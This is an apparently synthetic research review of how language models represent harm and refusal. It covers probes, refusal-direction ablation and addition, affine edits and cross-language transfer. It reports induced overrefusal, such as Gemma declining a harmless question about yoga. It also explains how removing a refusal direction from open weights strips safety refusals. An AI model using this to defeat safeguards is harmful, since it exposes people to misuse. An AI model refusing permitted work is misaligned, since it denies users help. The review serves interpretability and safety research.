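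Tsatsos's XSTest results are better evidence for a signal learned in pretraining, because the probes on base models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. Tsatsos also applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, so a boundary learned before instruction tuning still works after it. Instruction tuning also seems to improve the separation, since probes trained on the chat models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the base models' probes did on the base models.

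Separation in a base model shows that refusal training isn't needed to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but the base model may still represent refusal. Tsatsos points to earlier work that found refusal-related structure in base models too, and pretraining text can contain conversations in which someone declines a request.

Removing the direction that produces refusals leaves most of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts intact at the tokens of the request, so the direction that separates the prompts and the one that produces refusals do not appear to be the same. Llorente-Saguer reports that refusal-ablated models match their originals to within 0.003 AUROC. That figure fits a transfer test, in which a direction from the instruction-tuned model separates the ablated model's activations as well as the ablated model's own direction does, to within 0.003. When each model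 gets its own optimised direction, as in the table, the gap reaches 0.007 in Qwen2.5. The catch rate in that family also drops from 83.4% to 71.8%, though the second figure has a 95% confidence interval from 45.5% to 84.0%. In Llama 3.2, the ablated model scores slightly higher than the original. Determining how far recognising harm and refusing are causally separate signals requires interventions on each.

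### The Gemma 3 exception

Harmful and harmless prompts can be separable in both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but along different directions. Llorente-Saguer took the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in each base model and applied that direction to the tuned version. In Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2, the base and tuned directions were 17° to 39° apart, and the base direction's AUROC on the tuned model was within 0.010 of the tuned direction's. In Gemma 3 the two were 73° apart, and the base direction's AUROC was 0.922, against 0.979 for the tuned direction. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the tuned direction caught 75.1%. On the refusal-ablated Gemma, the base direction caught only 10.0%.

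Each Gemma version's own direction still scored 0.969 or higher, so the harm signal was still present. Something in Gemma's instruction tuning moved the direction, and nobody has explained why the other families differ.

The angle is a poor predictor of how much separation is lost. Tsatsos shows that if both classes were round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, a direction at an angle θ from the best one would keep cos θ of the separation between them, measured in standard deviations. For 73° that is 29%. Under the same assumption, Gemma's two AUROCs correspond to separations of 2.88 standard deviations for the native direction and 2.01 for the borrowed one, so the borrowed direction kept about 70%. Tsatsos found a smaller gap in the DeepSeek-trained models, which kept 88% to 98% of the separation where their angles predicted 82% to 86%. A classifier's score depends only on movement along its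 own direction, and some of the rotation may lie in directions that do not affect the score.

Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also rotated directions unrelated to harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from non-safety labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and found that they rotated by comparable amounts.

### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while most real requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with Llorente-Saguer's average catch rate of 79.7% finds about 80 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Out of roughly 1,079 alarms, about 80 are right, or 7.4%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful,

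share of alarms that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A better direction would barely help at this threshold. Even if a filter caught all 100 harmful requests, only 9.1% of its 1,099 alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the current direction's catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Llorente-Saguer's 750 harmless test prompts are too few to measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm among them is already 0.13%.

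The number of false alarms also depends on how many harmless requests sound alarming. If 2% of them do and a filter flags 30% of those, a rate within the range Tsatsos measured on OR-Bench, they alone would produce about 600 false alarms per 100,000 harmless requests.

A filter like this can still be useful as a first stage. It reduces 100,000 requests to about 1,100 while keeping four-fifths of the harmful ones, and a slower check can then examine those 1,100. Llorente-Saguer estimates that reading a direction adds about 4 milliseconds when the model is processing the prompt anyway. Results from four dedicated safety classifiers on the same test prompts suggest how well a second stage might work. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate and took 50 milliseconds per prompt. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, caught 93.2% in 74 milliseconds.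 ShieldGemma is larger than both, with 9 billion, but caught only 30.4% despite an AUROC of 0.939. Latent Guard, which reads the model's own activations as Llorente-Saguer's method does, caught 57.6%.

### Two readings of the same layer

The directions so far came from max-pooled activations. For the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer also took the difference in means at the last token of the chat template, as Arditi and colleagues did to construct their refusal direction. At the same layer, this direction was on average 73° (range 63° to 78°) from the optimised max-pooled direction from the same templated prompts. Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activation it came from. Each also worked on the other kind, with the max-pooled direction scoring 0.983 on last-token activations and the last-token direction scoring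 0.940 on max-pooled ones.

Directions this far apart can both work because a direction separates two classes well whenever the distance between their means along it is large compared with the spread along it. Suppose harmful activations average 4 units higher than harmless ones in the first entry of the vector and 1 unit higher in the second, and that within each class the two entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. Each entry alone then separates the means by four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998, even though the two directions are at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many such directions.

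Even on one set of activations, very different directions can separate harmful from harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer's direction fitted for angle scores was also about 73° from the difference in means, and it still averaged 0.962.

Llorente-Saguer next removed a direction from the recorded activations and fitted a new one to what remained. Later layers never process these altered activations, as they would if the direction were ablated while the model ran. With max-pooled activations from the raw prompts, removing the difference in means and refitting cut the average AUROC to 0.598 in the four instruction-tuned models. For Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, AUROC fell almost to chance, at 0.516 and 0.540. With last-token activations, AUROC was 0.780 after the same procedure.

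Llorente-Saguer interprets the drop as evidence that the signal is concentrated along one direction in each kind of reading. However, part of the drop follows from the arithmetic. Removing the difference in means makes the two class averages identical in the fitting data, so no new direction can separate the classes by their averages. In the example above, the difference in means is (4, 1). After its removal, only the direction (−1, 4) is left, and both classes have the same mean along it, so AUROC falls to 0.5. Yet the original data contained two perpendicular directions that each separated the classes almost perfectly. We can therefore infer little from the refit AUROC of 0.598 about how many directions originally carried the signal. Any remaining separation must come from differences in the shapes of the two classes, or from test prompts whose averages differ from those of the fitting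 prompts.

Finding a direction in one reading and removing it from the other avoids this problem. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from max-pooled activations at the same layer and refitted, AUROC changed by at most 0.020 with the chat template and 0.010 without it. Removing the same direction from last-token activations lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40.

The phrase "the harm direction" is therefore incomplete without the tokens, pooling and layer used to extract it. A researcher who erased the last-token direction might conclude that the harm signal was gone, while another who pooled over the request's tokens would find it almost untouched. Llorente-Saguer treats each result as specific to its extraction protocol and leaves open whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or separate ones. The last token may also carry more information about the coming refusal.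 Of the positions Zhao and colleagues tested, only the last instruction token clearly grouped prompts by harmfulness.

The size of these angles may also be misleading, because a few entries of the residual stream have very large values. Tsatsos found that these entries dominate angles computed on unscaled activations. In one model, the resulting cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 between subsets of the data, so Tsatsos rescaled every entry before comparing directions. Llorente-Saguer's method does not rescale them. The removal tests support the same conclusion and do not depend on interpreting an angle.

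Token position can affect how well harmful and harmless prompts separate. In five chat models, *Skin-Deep* (2026) found separation effect sizes of 1.98 to 4.63 when averaging over tokens, but no more than 0.27 at the first token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token cannot carry information about the request that follows. Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction caught 69.3% of harmful prompts when applied to the last token of the raw text, and 90.8% when applied to the last token of the template.

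### The claim that refusal is nonlinear

*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) rejects the linear account. The study covered six instruction-tuned models with up to about 3 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. The researchers recorded last-token activations for harmful instructions and for Alpaca prompts, then plotted them in a few dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. PCA is linear, while t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed mainly to keep neighbouring points together.

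They scored each plot with the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which compares distances within and between classes. For two classes in D dimensions it is

GDV = (1 / √D) · [(d₊ + d₋) / 2 − d₊₋]

where d₊ and d₋ are the average distances between two harmful points and between two harmless points, and d₊₋ is the average distance from a harmful point to a harmless one. The calculation first standardises each dimension and halves it. A value of 0 means that the classes overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. The best PCA plot for each model scored between −0.40 and −0.51, the best t-SNE plot between −0.60 and −0.73, and the best UMAP plot between −0.65 and −0.89. From this, and from smaller clusters visible within the classes, Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is nonlinear and has several dimensions.

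The score cannot support that conclusion, because it measures how compact the classes are rather than whether a straight boundary separates them. For example, a plot could have equal numbers of prompts at each corner of a square, with harmful prompts at the top two corners and harmless ones at the bottom two. A horizontal line would separate the classes perfectly. After the GDV's rescaling, the sides of the square have length 1. Two prompts from the same class share a corner half the time and are otherwise 1 apart, so their average distance is 0.5. A harmful and a harmless prompt are either 1 or 1.41 apart, which averages 1.21. The GDV is (0.5 − 1.21) / 1.41, or −0.50, about the same as the best PCA score in the study.

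Suppose a nonlinear method redraws each class as one tight cluster, with the clusters at opposite corners. The score improves to −1, although a straight line already separated the classes perfectly. Since t-SNE and UMAP tend to pull neighbours into compact clusters, we would expect them to score better even on data with an excellent linear boundary.

PCA plots can also understate linear separation, because PCA ignores the labels. In Llorente-Saguer's models, scoring prompts by the leading principal component of the harmless activations gave an average AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.975 for scoring by the difference in means. Both studies include Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Hildebrandt and colleagues saw harmful and harmless prompts mixed in the model's early layers and found the best PCA separation at layer 12 of 16. Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction reached an AUROC of 0.979 at layer 6,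 also using the last token but without the chat template.

A linear boundary can separate harmful from harmless prompts well even when the data contain clusters and curves. Harmful requests might, for example, form one cluster for fraud and another for weapons, with both on the same side of a plane. A direct test is to train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the full activations and see whether the nonlinear one does better. Zhou and colleagues did this with three classes of prompt: ordinary, openly malicious and disguised. After the first layer of a Mistral 7B model, the linear classifier was right 39% of the time, close to chance, while a neural network was right 98% of the time. Five layers later, still early in the network, both reached 99.8%. The initial gap may reflect real nonlinear structure, or the linear classifier's default settings may have suited those activations badly.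 Wang and colleagues likewise found that linear classifiers and a small neural network all reached 99.0% on familiar prompts in Gemma 3 4B, and that all of them failed on the edited, harmless versions.

No classifier could improve much on the 99% reached in these comparisons. A more demanding test would use prompts on which linear probes make many mistakes, such as the alarming but harmless ones in OR-Bench. If a nonlinear classifier trained on the same data reliably corrected those mistakes, that would be evidence that a linear boundary misses some information about harm.

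Hildebrandt and colleagues also claim that the mechanism varies by architecture, with the distinction emerging early in Qwen2, peaking in the early to middle layers of Bloom and building gradually in Llama. Those patterns come from PCA, and t-SNE and UMAP often give different results. For the smaller Bloom model, the best layer is 5 of 24 by PCA, 23 by t-SNE and 22 by UMAP. For the larger Qwen2 model, it is 4 of 28 by PCA, 2 by t-SNE and 18 by UMAP. The study labels prompts by their dataset, not by whether the model refused them, so its plots compare harmful instructions with Alpaca prompts. Surface differences between the sources could explain some of the early separation in Qwen2.

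Llorente-Saguer's results give firmer support for variation between model families. Of the families studied, only Qwen2.5 has the weak middle layers, and only Gemma 3 has the large rotation after instruction tuning. These families differ in where a linear direction lies and how well it works at each layer, which does not require a curved boundary.

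## What happens when the refusal direction is added or removed

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might play no part in how the model replies. To test this, Arditi and colleagues removed and added such directions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found a direction that sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests when removed and made the model refuse harmless ones when added. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but researchers have since run the same two tests on newer open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, uses them as a routine check on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

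### Choosing one direction from many

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for each layer and post-instruction token by subtracting the model's mean activation on 128 harmless prompts from its mean activation on 128 harmful ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. They used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose one direction, then tested it on prompts they had not used in either step.

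Generating a full reply for every candidate and prompt would have been slow, so the researchers looked only at how the reply was likely to begin. Each model opens most of its refusals in one or two ways, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". If P is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens that usually open its refusals, the score is

log(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means even odds of refusal, and a positive score means refusal is more likely than not. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate direction whose removal lowered this score most on harmful prompts. They also required that adding the direction make the average score on harmless prompts positive.

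They also used the score to discard harmful validation prompts that a model would probably answer and harmless ones it would probably refuse. This made the comparison cleaner, but the remaining harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so a direction chosen using the remaining prompts could track either harmfulness or refusal.

### The two interventions

Activation addition adds the whole difference in means, r = μ₊ − μ₋, to the residual stream:

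h′ = h + r

In the earlier example with six points, r is (4, 2). Adding it to the harmless activation (−1, −1) gives (3, 1), which happens to be one of the three harmful activations. Arditi and colleagues added r at every token, but only at the layer it came from, because the residual stream carries it to later layers.

Directional ablation uses the same direction scaled to length one, written r̂:

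h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

The harmful activation (3, 1) has a component of (2.8, 1.4) along r̂. Subtracting this component leaves (0.2, −0.4), whose projection onto r̂ is 0.2 × 0.894 − 0.4 × 0.447 = 0.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token because later components could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. Ablating it this widely may not be necessary. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, removed a similar direction at one layer at a time. When they removed it at the most effective middle layer, Qwen2.5 7B refused almost no harmful requests, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each refused fewer than 15%. Removing it at layers outside the middle of the network had much less effect.

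Subtracting r suppresses refusal about as much as ablating it does, but the two affect harmless prompts differently. In the example, ablation leaves the harmless mean at (0, 0), while subtraction moves it to (−4, −2), farther from the harmful mean than any of the original points. Arditi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 7B, where subtraction pushed harmless activations well outside their normal range.

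### Results on harmful and harmless requests

In the removal test, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench without intervention, and far fewer with the direction ablated. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

The gap between 1% and 15% comes from replies that contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything dangerous. For example, when Llama 3 70B was asked after ablation for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. The safety score therefore better measures how often the model gave harmful help.

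Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama 3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did so without difficulty. This suggests that the direction acts on the decision to refuse, and that ablating it doesn't just block the stock phrases that open a refusal, though this is a single demonstration.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models normally answered these but refused when r was added. Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and it called a list of verbs in the present continuous illegal and unethical.

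Adding the vector affected some models more than others. On the harmless validation prompts, it gave an average score of 7.68 in Llama 3 8B, a near-certain refusal. In Llama 3 70B the score was 0.13, barely better than even odds of refusal, so that model's direction only just met the requirement for selection. Removing the direction had a more consistent effect. Even in Qwen 72B, which had the weakest result, the average score on harmful prompts fell to −4.25, or about a 1.4% chance of opening with a refusal.

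Anyone who has a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction with little change in most benchmark scores. Developers who release weights openly therefore cannot rely on refusal training to prevent misuse. Arditi and colleagues judged that their finding did not substantially change the risks of open release, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

### Why zero may not be neutral

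Directional ablation sets the projection to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". This works in the six-point example because the harmless mean is (0, 0). If every activation is shifted by (2, 1), the harmless mean becomes (2, 1) and the harmful mean becomes (6, 3). Their difference is still (4, 2), so the direction does not change. The harmful activation (3, 1) becomes (5, 2), and ablating it gives (0.2, −0.4), as before. Its projection is now zero, but the harmless mean has a projection of 2.24, so ablation has overshot the harmless mean by half the distance between the two class means.

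Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose measuring refusal from a reference point instead of from zero. A linear function of an activation is a weighted sum of its entries, and an affine function may add a constant. With the harmless mean as the reference point, the amount of refusal in an activation is

α = r·(h − μ₋) / ‖r‖²

On this scale the harmless mean scores 0 and the harmful mean scores 1. The shifted activation (5, 2) scores 0.7, as (3, 1) did before the shift. To set an activation to a chosen level α, the method removes its component along the direction, restores the component that the harmless mean has, and adds α times r:

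h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂ + (r̂·μ₋) r̂ + αr

With α = 0, (5, 2) becomes (2.2, 0.6), which has the same projection as the harmless mean. With α = 1, it becomes (6.2, 2.6), which has the same projection as the harmful mean.

The affine correction mattered most in RWKV, a recurrent model that reads text by updating a running state instead of using attention. Plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, whereas the affine version left it coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in RWKV than in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues didn't have this problem with the transformers they tested, perhaps partly because they rejected directions whose removal disturbed the model's behavior on harmless prompts. A direction along which the mean activation for harmless prompts was far from zero would have tended to fail that check.

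The affine method also makes the result depend less on the prompt. Plain addition moves every activation by the same amount, so harmful and harmless prompts stay as far apart as before, whereas the affine edit sets them all to the same level along the refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts had nearly the same probability of refusal when this level was set somewhat below 0 or above 1. In some of the ten models they studied, none of the methods fully controlled refusal. They suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that removing it may not erase all the relevant information.

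### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because a model rarely refuses harmful requests once the direction is removed, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Both claims are weaker than in logic, where a single refusal without the direction would show that it was not necessary.

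The paper's own results with Llama 2 show how much the claim that refusal requires this direction depends on context. Llama 2's default system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. After the direction was removed, a classifier counted how many HarmBench requests the model answered harmfully with and without that prompt.

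| Model with the direction removed | Harmful answers, default system prompt | Harmful answers, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Some of the other replies may have been vague or off topic, so these figures do not give a refusal rate. But the fall from 62.9% to 4.4% strongly suggests that explicit instructions can stop Llama 2 from giving harmful answers without using the ablated direction. The same safety instructions had little effect on the ablated Qwen 7B, whose harmful answers fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% when Llama 2's prompt replaced its own. Arditi and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 is more responsive to system prompts.

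The addition test shows that the direction can trigger refusal in a network that otherwise works normally, but the later layers still have to turn the added vector into a polite sentence with a reason. The vector also has to be large enough, and the scores for Llama 3 70B suggest that the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is not always large enough to make refusal likely.

### Whether the direction is the only one, and what it represents

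Picking the best of 160 candidates shows that at least one direction works, but not how many others would. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two perpendicular components exceeds 5. Suppose harmful requests have 3 units of each component and harmless requests have none. Removing either component from a harmful request lowers the sum from 6 to 3, so the model stops refusing. Adding 6 units of either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Each direction passes both tests, so an experimenter who found one might well describe it as the direction for refusal and never look for the other.

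The example is invented, but later work found that real models also have several directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though these directions share a large common component. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say their method for finding the direction is probably not the best.

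Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear. They call it the refusal direction because of its effect, and note that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. Evidence from base models gives some support to "harm". In four pairs of base and chat models, activations for harmful prompts aligned with the chat model's refusal direction about as strongly in the base model as in the chat model, although the base model does not refuse harmful requests by default. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training reused an existing representation. However, the harmful and harmless prompts also differed in vocabulary and phrasing, which might partly explain the alignment in base models.

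Gemma's excuses about yoga and verbs are weaker evidence that the added vector made it represent the requests as harmful. Refusals in training data usually cite harm, so a model pushed directly into refusing would probably give the same excuses.

The names in later papers reflect the uncertainty. Aziz and colleagues also take the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the input, and call it a harmfulness direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, which at least ties the direction to behaviour. If nearly all the refused prompts are harmful, though, the two comparisons will give similar directions.

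### The same direction in other languages

If the direction only tracked English vocabulary, it should have little effect on requests in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by machine-translating the English prompts used by Arditi and colleagues into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian, Thai and Yoruba. The test set had 572 harmful requests per language. An automatic classifier judged the replies after they were translated back into English.

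Removing a direction computed only from English prompts greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language where the model had refused them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing any one of these directions raised compliance to close to 90% or above across the languages in which the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction instead reduced Gemma 2's compliance to zero in most languages.

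Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that the directions from different languages are nearly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity peaks around the same layer for most pairs of languages. The simplest interpretation is that the model converts requests in different languages into a partly shared form, and that refusal depends on this form. English spelling and punctuation can't account for the result, but translation preserves the topic and often the form of a command, so the shared form could represent something broader than harm.

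Yoruba was the exception. Even without intervention, Llama 3.1 complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English vector in Gemma 2 lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Yoruba was the only language tested with very few resources for training and evaluating models, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether other such languages would show the same problem.

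*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language after a direction taken from one of these languages was removed.

| Source of the removed direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
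|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transfer well. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language, because compliance in their columns was already high before the intervention. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase, and it had some effect in English too. The Bashkir direction failed more clearly. It was almost perpendicular to the English direction at the layer used for the test, and removing it left English refusals nearly intact. This makes it a useful control, since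 it shows that deleting a direction from the residual stream does not automatically stop refusals.

Even when languages share a refusal direction, models may refuse less in some of them because harmful requests may not register strongly along it. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, which they measured with the silhouette score. This score compares how close each point is to its own group with how close it is to the other. In Llama 3.1, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. But the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so the silhouette score does not predict refusal very well.

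Aziz and colleagues, who tested the same three models in 23 languages, offer a better-supported explanation. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with abundant data, but only 43.9% in six with little. A direction computed from the first ten still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most. But harmful prompts had lower projections onto this direction in the six languages with little data, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

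This is the threshold problem that Tsatsos found when moving a probe between datasets, except that here it affects the model's own behaviour. The AUROC may be inflated, because the translated prompts keep the easy contrast between openly harmful instructions and everyday ones, but the intervention does not depend on it. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction in Qwen2.5 7B, the model refused many of the harmful requests it had previously failed to refuse. The languages with less data needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rates. The model still failed to refuse some harmful requests, so a low projection cannot fully explain the missing refusals.

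## Whether recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

Aziz and colleagues found that, in languages with little training data, a model can carry information about harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that a chat model has separate signals for how harmful a request is and whether to refuse it, and that the two are clearest at different tokens. They tested this on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

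### Prompts on which harm and refusal disagree

Most prompts don help to separate recognising harm from refusing, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore sorted prompts into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The informative prompts are the harmful ones the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused a harmless request to suggest the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

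At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations of the refused harmful requests to get a centre μ₊, and those of the accepted harmless requests to get a centre μ₋. They then scored the activation h of every other prompt by the difference between two cosine similarities:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)

A positive score means that h points more towards the harmful centre. Suppose μ₊ is (3, 4) and μ₋ is (4, 3). The activation (0, 5) has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the two centres, so its score is 0.2, while (5, 0) scores −0.2. The length of h does not affect the sign, so s is positive exactly when

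h·(μ₊/‖μ₊‖ − μ₋/‖μ₋‖) > 0

At a single layer, the rule is therefore a linear classifier with a threshold fixed at zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best threshold.

At the last instruction token, requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. This change appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

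The evidence that the template token represents refusal is stronger than the evidence that the last instruction token represents harm, because of where the prompts came from. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which also supplied some of the accepted harmless ones. Most accepted harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. For the last instruction token, however, the researchers could find more accepted harmful requests by leaving out the closing template tokens, which makes the models refuse less. If those requests came from AdvBench or JailbreakBench, they shared a source with the prompts that defined the harmful centre. The refused harmless requests and the accepted harmful ones might then both land on the expected side because of their style. The last instruction token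 is also sometimes just a punctuation mark, and in Llorente-Saguer's data, harmful and harmless datasets differed sharply in final punctuation. These problems don't easily explain the result at the template token, where prompts landed away from others from the same source and near those that received the same kind of reply.

Averaging s over all layers at the last instruction token gives each prompt a harmfulness score, and the same calculation at the last template token gives a refusal score. In Llama 2, the two scores rose together for refused harmful and accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests had clearly low harmfulness scores, while many accepted harmful requests still had positive harmfulness scores.

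### Two directions with a small cosine

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. Their refusal direction is the difference in means between refused and accepted requests at the last template token. For both, they mainly used harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, so the two directions come from much the same contrast and differ mainly in the token where it was measured.

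In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues call this low because activations for held-out instructions have an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refuses and −0.14 when it accepts. But those figures compare activations with a direction, not two directions with each other. Two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so an overlap of 0.1 is small but probably not due to chance.

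Later studies report similar values. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. The absolute cosine between a harm axis and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity in longer conversations.

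Token position accounts for much of the difference between the harm and refusal directions. When Reblitz-Richardson took both from the instruction token in GPT-OSS, they were almost the same (cosine 0.977 after rescaling the activations), because the two contrasts used overlapping prompts. A small cosine between directions from different tokens could mean that the model represents two concepts, or one concept differently at each position, and only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities.

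Zhao and colleagues first added each direction to harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at the layer where it worked best, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use the harm signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that this signal alone is not always enough. In the model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded before reaching the output.

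In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction also varied more across kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. One would expect this pattern from a model that gives much the same refusal to every kind of harmful request.

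### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction to an ordinary request can produce a refusal, so a refusal alone cannot show whether the two directions do the same thing. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the directions should have different effects. They followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" normally resembles a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless.

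Without intervention, Qwen2 answered "No" to most of the harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 behaved similarly.

If the two directions carried the same signal, they should push the answer the same way. A direction that only triggers refusal should favour "No", while one that makes the request seem harmful should favour "Certainly". The different answers are therefore evidence that the directions have different effects inside the model, which a small cosine similarity between them cannot establish.

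The experiment could still be steering preferences for particular words. In every version of the question, "Certainly" was the answer for a harmful request, so a direction that favoured agreement would produce the same result as one that changed the model's judgement of harm. There is some evidence that the refusal direction affects such word preferences. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although there is no evidence that this made the requests seem more harmful. Adding it left the answer at "No", but the model was already answering "No", so that result alone is weak evidence.

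The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template tokens next to the answer, because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction tokens alone. That result is arguably better evidence for their claim than the main comparison, because only the harmfulness direction changed the answer when both were confined to the request. It is also less likely that the harmfulness direction simply made the model prefer "Certainly", because it had to influence the answer through the later tokens' processing of the request.

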